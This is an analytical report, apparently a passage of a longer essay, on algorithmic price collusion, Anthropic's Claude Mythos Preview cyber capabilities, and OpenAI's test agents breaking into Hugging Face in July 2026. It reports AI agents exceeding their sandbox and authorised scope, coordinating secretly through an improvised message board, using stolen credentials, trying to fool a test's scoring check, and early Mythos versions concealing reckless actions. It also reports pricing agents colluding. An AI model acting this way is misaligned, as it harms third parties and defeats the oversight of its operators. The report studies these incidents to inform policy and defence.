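The second problem was establishing causation, since stations might have bought the software because business was already changing in their area. The economists therefore used the behaviour of each station's brand, such as the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted the software, as an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable is a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the factor being studied, in this case adoption. A brand's headquarters may help to pay for new technology, which makes its stations more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The method would give misleading results if headquarters changed something else about pricing at the same time.

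| Stations | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopters | about 15% higher |
| Those with no local competitor | no increase |
| Those in markets of two or three stations where only some adopted | no increase |
| Those in markets of two or three stations where all adopted | almost 40% higher |

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because sources give different figures. The pattern across markets comes from the published abstract, and the percentages come from Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted paper. A 2020 working paper by Assad and the same colleagues gave smaller figures, 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs in which both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, and later reviews still quote these. The announcement of a talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30% for markets of two or three stations.

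The comparison between markets is the best evidence that the software weakened competition. Margins did not rise at adopting stations that had no competitors, or at those whose nearby competitor had not adopted. Both should have gained if the software raised margins just by predicting demand better. Where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, although ordinary price matching would look much the same.

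*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that the German results strongly suggest the algorithms adapted in order to collude. An earlier review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), was more cautious and called the evidence in the working paper "weak positive". It pointed out that nobody knew whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, one supplier's program might have coordinated them, rather than separate programs learning to cooperate. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

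Speed alone might also keep prices high. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that when all firms use fast automated pricing, prices can reach collusive levels without the usual collusive strategies. A shop gains little from a price cut if its competitor is certain to match it within minutes. In their model, however, prices can rise even when only one firm has the faster technology, and this did not happen at the German stations. The results where all stations adopted algorithmic pricing fit either explanation.

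Customers had little chance of noticing. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that costs €1.40 (both figures are invented), a 40% higher margin adds about 3 cents, which is easy to miss among the daily movements of petrol prices. The economists reported the effect in 2020, about three years after it began, and could do so only because Germany publishes the prices. A station owner who bought the software to raise profits would have seen them rise and had no particular reason to look further.

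### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models don't need a long training period in each market, because they have already learned from large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the basic design of Calvano and colleagues with a language model setting each firm's price. They instructed each model, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating, punishing price cuts or avoiding price wars, and did not reveal that the competitor was also a machine. After each period, each model could see both firms' prices and its own sales.

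The models quickly reached prices and profits well above the competitive level, as did the newer GPT-5.2 in later tests. These results weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to matter in practice.

Small differences in the wording of the instructions had large effects. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but with the first version, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. A manager could easily write that version without thinking of collusion.

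Fish and colleagues also investigated why the models behaved this way. Models with the reminder wrote more often about avoiding price wars in the notes they produced before choosing a price. To test whether these notes affected the price, the researchers returned the simulation to an earlier point and replaced a model's notes with notes from another session that advised against price wars. The model then set a substantially higher price. The notes about price wars were therefore at least part of the cause, although nobody yet knows what in the models' training led them to write such notes. The researchers cite work by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with high cognitive skills also preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled managers undercut their competitors and earned less.

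Follow-up studies have found limits to this collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents, meaning they valued future profit highly, settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. The markup was 36% with three agents, but fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion also weakened when one agent was less patient than the other. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices stayed close to the competitive level for all 1,000 periods.

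This last result seems to conflict with Fish and colleagues, who found that collusion survived when firms used different kinds of pricing agent. The difference may arise because the language model was paired with a Q-learning competitor that had hardly begun to learn. Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands of periods in the 2020 simulations, but here it had only a thousand. The effect of the number of sellers is more useful for judging real markets. A town with two petrol stations is at much greater risk than an online marketplace with dozens of sellers.

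People also have to let the algorithm set prices. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in an experiment could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Many did, but there was only limited evidence that this increased collusion. Simulations in which every firm uses an algorithm from the start may therefore overstate the danger. However, Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods.

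Researchers have begun to test remedies. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests changing the agents' instructions, reducing their profits by the damages they could expect to pay, and adding another active participant to the market. Fish and colleagues expect instructions to be difficult to regulate, because harmless-looking phrases can affect prices so much. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how large the threat is outside the markets studied so far.

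### RealPage and the pooling of data

The best-known legal dispute over pricing software involves a different mechanism. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers, as Strupp (2026) recounts in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The renters alleged that landlords supplied private information about their rents and vacancies, and that the software used it to recommend higher rents to competing landlords.

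Clark and Ershov compare such claims to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a third party instead of talking to each other. This could work even if the software learned nothing about punishment. Its power would come from data that competitors normally keep from each other, and from landlords' decisions to supply that data and follow the software's recommendations. If the renters are right that the landlords meant to coordinate, the landlords expected the result, though their tenants did not.

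Pooling data need not raise prices. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* that sharing occupancy figures can intensify competition, because firms then compete under actual conditions instead of setting prices for average ones. They also argue that firms gain less from collusion when most of their units are full, because they have little room for each other's customers anyway. This is a reason to examine what a system does with the data before assuming that it hurts tenants.

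On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements in which 41 landlords and managers will pay $359.9 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. The money will be divided using estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, but these estimates are not court findings. The landlords have also agreed to change their business practices, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements do not cover RealPage itself, and the case against it and the remaining defendants continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The District of Columbia has also agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords, according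 to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. In October 2025, New York State banned rent-setting software that coordinates landlords, and California banned the use of shared pricing algorithms to restrain trade in any industry.

These state laws address algorithms that competitors share. Two firms that use separate Q-learning programs in the same market may have no agreement, no pooled data and no messages that a court could examine. Under current law in most countries, a firm may adopt pricing software on its own. Even so, firms that do not understand their software cannot expect much sympathy. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

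Investigators can experiment on pricing software, which they can't do with human suspects. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and agencies obtain the programs and run them in a copy of the market under investigation. Clark and Ershov would also consider testing programs before any harm occurs and flagging those that punish price cuts. The simulated programs lost most of their coordination when they met new partners, so such a test should also include the competitors' programs, in the state they had reached after learning from one another. No firm could run that test alone, because it would need its competitors' software.

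## Claude Mythos Preview and the ability to find and exploit software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. It was a general-purpose model, but it had turned out to be extremely good at finding ways to break into computers. Anthropic, and anyone it chose to share the model with, could now search much of the world's important software for weaknesses.

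The operators of Claude Mythos Preview noticed the new power themselves and told the public within weeks, whereas outside economists needed about three years to report the effect of pricing software on German petrol prices.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to crash a machine or take control of it. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about, so they have had no chance to repair it. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws but differ in what they do after finding one.

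### A by-product of better coding

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic's security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, says the company did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. It attributes the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives much the same explanation. This is plausible because a programmer must understand what could go wrong to repair a flaw, and an attacker needs the same understanding. But "not explicitly" leaves open how many of the coding tasks in the training data involved security, and outsiders can't inspect that data.

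Mythos Preview was an abrupt improvement on Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never managed to build an exploit on its own. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. When Carlini and colleagues turned the experiment into a standard test, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times.

The test was easier than a real attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the testers had removed some of the browser's defences, and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has since fixed. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

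A sudden jump like this can come from gradual progress. Suppose that an exploit takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed in about 36%. These numbers are invented, and real models can retry a step, but the example shows how a skill can look absent in one model and strong in the next, even if nobody aimed for it.

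Anthropic's staff used the model to look for zero-days and found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic paid outside experts to check the severity ratings in 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases.

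The model also let non-specialists do such work. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

### Six weeks inside the company

Early in training, Anthropic's staff saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting its employees use it widely, to make sure it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

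In March, during those six weeks, Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was accurate, but it was out of date as a guide to Anthropic's best model.

In the terms of the purchasing example, the operators did not aim for this power, but they did measure it. They had been running security tests on their models for some time, and Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of these tests. They then tested it on real software, where zero-days are useful tests because the model can't have memorised them from its training data.

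Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. When Anthropic made its announcement, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues therefore published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from documents that they kept secret. When they release a document, anyone can recompute its code and confirm that Anthropic had it in April. Until then, the code does not help anyone judge the flaw. *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy SingerLewak, noted at the end of April that outsiders could only partly test the company's main claims.

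### The simulated attack on a company network

The best independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests is a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with weaknesses built in. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

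AISI reported its first results in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that imitates industrial equipment.

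| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never | never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | never |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. If they were equally good and succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. AISI points out that estimates of the best models' abilities may therefore change without any new release. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Anthropic also gave the stronger version to its partners, so the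 April results understated what those partners could use.

The ranges show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack without human guidance, using a modest amount of computing. AISI capped the computing for each attempt, and performance was still rising when the models reached the cap, so the results probably understate what the model could do in this environment.

Real networks are harder in other ways. AISI started the model inside the network, told it to attack, and left out the defensive software and security staff that many companies have. The model was not penalised for setting off alarms. With a success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker who can make five independent attempts without penalty will succeed at least once about 83% of the time. But in a company with an alert security team, the first failed attempt might lead staff to shut the attacker out before a second.

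AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was uncertain. In another outside test, which the system card reports, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs).

### Was it ahead of the trend?

Some security specialists thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched soon afterwards, did about as well on many tests and caused no catastrophe. *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, presents Mythos Preview as one point on a curve instead of a singular event, but describes the curve as getting steeper with every release.

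The research organisation Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit-building, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Part of the disagreement came from a mix-up of versions, since some early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

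AISI measures progress differently, by the length of the security tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster rate. AISI does not know whether this is a new trend or a one-off. Its test suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can no longer measure how far ahead the model is.

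The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws than on exploiting them. At 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million of free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for a search on that scale. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

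Mozilla shipped 271 fixes in a single month's Firefox release for flaws that the model had found, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's marketing page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. In a report summarised by Epoch, Mozilla itself said that the model was as good as elite researchers but found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

Epoch AI concludes that the advance in building exploits was large but the advance in finding flaws is uncertain. If that is right, part of the power that appeared in April existed before Mythos Preview, because earlier models could already find flaws but people lacked a reason to spend so much money looking for them.

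### Who received the model

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's release programme for Claude Mythos Preview, gave access to 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and could use the model to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

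The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders testing a system often make the same requests as attackers. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its choice of partners to prevent misuse.

That safeguard was imperfect. SingerLewak describes a reported case of unauthorised access to the model that involved an outside supplier. By the end of April Anthropic had not named the supplier or explained exactly what went wrong.

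In a progress report published on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities since the launch, or over 200 a day. People now struggled to verify, report and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. The manager in the purchasing example, who read ten orders a day, had a similar problem. Carlini and colleagues had already warned in April that they might eventually have to relax their rule that a person checks every report before it goes out, and promised to announce any such change.

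In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reported that they included communications companies and other operators of critical infrastructure, and that the expansion took the programme to 15 countries. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a three-level access scheme to which security teams can apply.

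### The power to decide who repairs first

A company in this position has power over others even if it never attacks anyone. In April Anthropic knew of thousands of unrepaired flaws in software that billions of people use. It decided which ones to check and report first, and software makers could not start on a repair until they received a report. It also decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview to search for flaws themselves, so one bank could check its systems with the best tool available while a rival had to wait.

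No rule required Anthropic to make these decisions. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold the model. Different managers could have decided to sell the model to everyone or not to sell it at all.

The main reason for restricting access was to give defenders a head start, so that they could fix the most widely used software first. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long, and some of them might be less careful. It argued that defenders should gain more than attackers in the long run, because they can use such models to remove flaws before they ship a product. During the transition, attackers may have the advantage, since they can use a flaw on the day they find it, while a fix has to be installed on every machine. The model's ability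 to build exploits made the head start more urgent, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the primary reasons for the limited release.

The head start also benefits people outside the programme. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw in Linux, a small hospital that runs Linux can get the fix without using the model, provided somebody there installs the update.

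Yet the benefit is uneven. A hospital may also depend on specialised software from a small supplier that was not on the list. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which takes the danger of broad access seriously, describes the programme in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. These firms already had some of the best security teams in the world. AISI's results suggest that small, weakly defended networks are the most exposed, but the organisations that own them were unlikely to qualify.

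Concentration also makes accountability a problem. The public has no say in the order of repairs, and a software maker that thinks Anthropic ranked its product too low has no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic acknowledged something like this when it suggested that an independent organisation, with members from government and business, might eventually be best placed to run the work, but six months later it was still running the access scheme itself.

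How much this matters depends on how long the advantage lasts. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's company network within weeks. If rivals catch up that fast, no single company holds the power for long, but defenders also get little of the extra time that justified the restriction. The restriction still seems reasonable as an emergency measure, because opening the model to everyone in April would have exposed thousands of flaws that no one had had time to fix. That is a reason for a delay, but not for one company to keep choosing who gets access once the emergency has become routine.

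### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI reached a similar point a few months later. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs, based on the model's abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still preparing. After more tests, it confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model to receive it.

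"Critical" means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This goes beyond what AISI could establish for Mythos Preview in April, when AISI's test ranges had no active defences. However, OpenAI classified its own model and decided what evidence was enough.

OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. Rather than withhold the whole model, as Anthropic had done with its own, OpenAI offered Astra to ordinary customers and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber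 Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also isolated the model more strictly and encrypted its checkpoints, the saved copies that a thief would want.

This arrangement spreads the benefits of a model more widely, but it relies on safeguards to stop customers from using restricted abilities. Anthropic took a similar approach with its next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and judged that breaking their cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible.

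In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to the newsletter thezvi.

### Models that may never come out

By then some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their newest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought that researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies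 to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and Axios published no test results, so the article is better evidence of what staff fear than of what the models can do. But unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including the intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

One proposal was to keep future models for internal use only. This would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but employees would still use them, for instance to speed up research on the next models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

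Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-behaved model it had released, and also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour. Because the model was so reliable, staff gave it harder tasks and more freedom, and checked on it less often. In rare cases, early versions took reckless measures to finish a task, and a few of them seemed to hide what they had done.

Internal use would also concentrate the power more than Project Glasswing did. About 50 outside organisations had access to Mythos Preview at its launch, and a government institute tested it and published the results. If a model never left the company, outsiders would learn of such a capability only from the company or from employees willing to talk to a reporter.

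## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into the computers that run its service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to a system of AI agents. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents used or who was running them.

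OpenAI staff were testing how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. Agents from this test attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but the staff did not realise this until 20 July.

### What the test was for

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. It proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", data that it should only be able to reach by breaking in. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide which safeguards the model needs, according to its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Filters that block dangerous requests would hide part of what a model can do, so OpenAI switched them off.

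OpenAI relied on sandboxes to contain the agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone and had no direct internet connection. It could install software through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's own network that fetched packages from outside for the agents. The operators therefore believed that an agent could reach its target and some software packages, but not other agents or third parties' computers. OpenAI (2026) still described the environment as "highly isolated" on 21 July, in its first public account of the incident.

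About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers also use. The research model was similar in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI started the test on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. A large share of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators had not intended this, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

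Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that other agents were also using Artifactory and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. The main independent account is by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

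On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets. By the afternoon, another agent was running its own commands on those servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined in.

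Within 13 hours of that first command, the agents had gone from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts belonging to customers of other online services. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

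### What many agents could do that one could not

The attack required several discoveries, and the message board let different agents make them. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Even with 700 isolated agents, the chance that any of them succeeds is less than one in a thousand. If the 700 share what they find, only one agent needs to make each discovery, and the chance that the group makes all three is over 99%.

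These figures are invented, and they assume the agents' attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so the real advantage would be smaller. But the example still shows why keeping the agents apart was an important safeguard, even though each had the same abilities on its own.

The board also preserved work when an agent's run ended. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. This second agent then organised hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received an assignment that could be traced to the second agent.

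A lone agent could not have run some of the experiments. An agent normally cannot find out how the test is scored, because it shuts down once it submits an answer. On the board, one agent could end its own run in a way that left information for the others. For these experiments, coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left, and some agents with a lot left also agreed. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

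The group was often inefficient. Agents overwrote each other's work and drew confident conclusions from a few observations. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when none replied. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped, but they think the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

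OpenAI had wanted its agents to collaborate, but only on a shared task and through a tool it had built for this. When it searched its training records after the incident, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own communication channels, a behaviour that training had then reinforced. OpenAI thinks the agents had generalised from exercises in which cooperation helped.

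### A test that the agents could already have passed

Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task, including the impossible ones. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Their instructions had also warned that any other approach would fail. So they set out to fool this second check.

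OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of the additional effort improved the agents' scores.

Investigators disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents were more interested in how the scoring worked. Many were already confident that their task had no solution to steal, but hoped to learn from records of other runs how to make a false success look real.

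To investigate this, the researchers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure for the group | 66 |
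| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60% of the agents as motivated mainly by the scoring program, and about 30% by solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues put only moderate weight on this result. They did not have time to check the classifications closely, and the motives overlap, since a record of another run might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. The classifier was also GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

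Wijk and colleagues' reading is still better supported than Hugging Face's earlier one. Hugging Face had to infer the agents' purpose from a log of their actions, while Wijk and colleagues could search the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. The two readings are also closer than they first appear, because most agents were interested in both purposes.

The agents' written reasoning also indicates that they often recognised that they were breaking rules. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, though such hesitation rarely stopped them. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. One agent refused to take part. Another decided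 not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but went on using the stolen credentials.

### Ten weeks from the first message to recognition

The July message board was not the first. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and several people at OpenAI had seen signs of this.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training asked others for a missing file | No known response |
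| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff let it continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory crash | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the service |
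| 7–8 July | Agents in new runs started another message board | OpenAI had approved the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face |

In early July, OpenAI's security team treated the problem mainly as a weakness in Artifactory. They closed the route the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. The rebuild also happened to clear the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled this incident were not aware of the message board or of how significant it was. But a different team had seen such messages in May, and the responders on 27 June had identified Artifactory as an improvised message board. The people who decided to restart the test did not have all the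 relevant facts known within the company.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The decision on 27 June supports Axios' harsher conclusion, because somebody had investigated the alert and knew which test was responsible.

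Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. It then tried to use AI agents to analyse the intruder's actions, but the commercial models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had turned such filters off for the attacking agents. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

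On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that their own agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the case. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

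Nobody at OpenAI had deliberately stopped the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large group of agents suddenly stopped running, including all 11 that the researchers' AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but could not identify it. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Whatever stopped the agents on 12 July resembles the credit line in the purchasing example, because it limited them although nobody seems to have put it there for that purpose.

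The agents' power also outlasted the runs that produced it. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator control, without having to repeat the original discoveries.

### OpenAI's response and its training pauses

On 19 July OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that were still active. The next day it blocked the test altogether and started cutting its research environment off from the internet. By 23 July it had reported that the research model and closely related models were shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It had missed a little-used version from the same family, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

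OpenAI also delayed training of its most advanced models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

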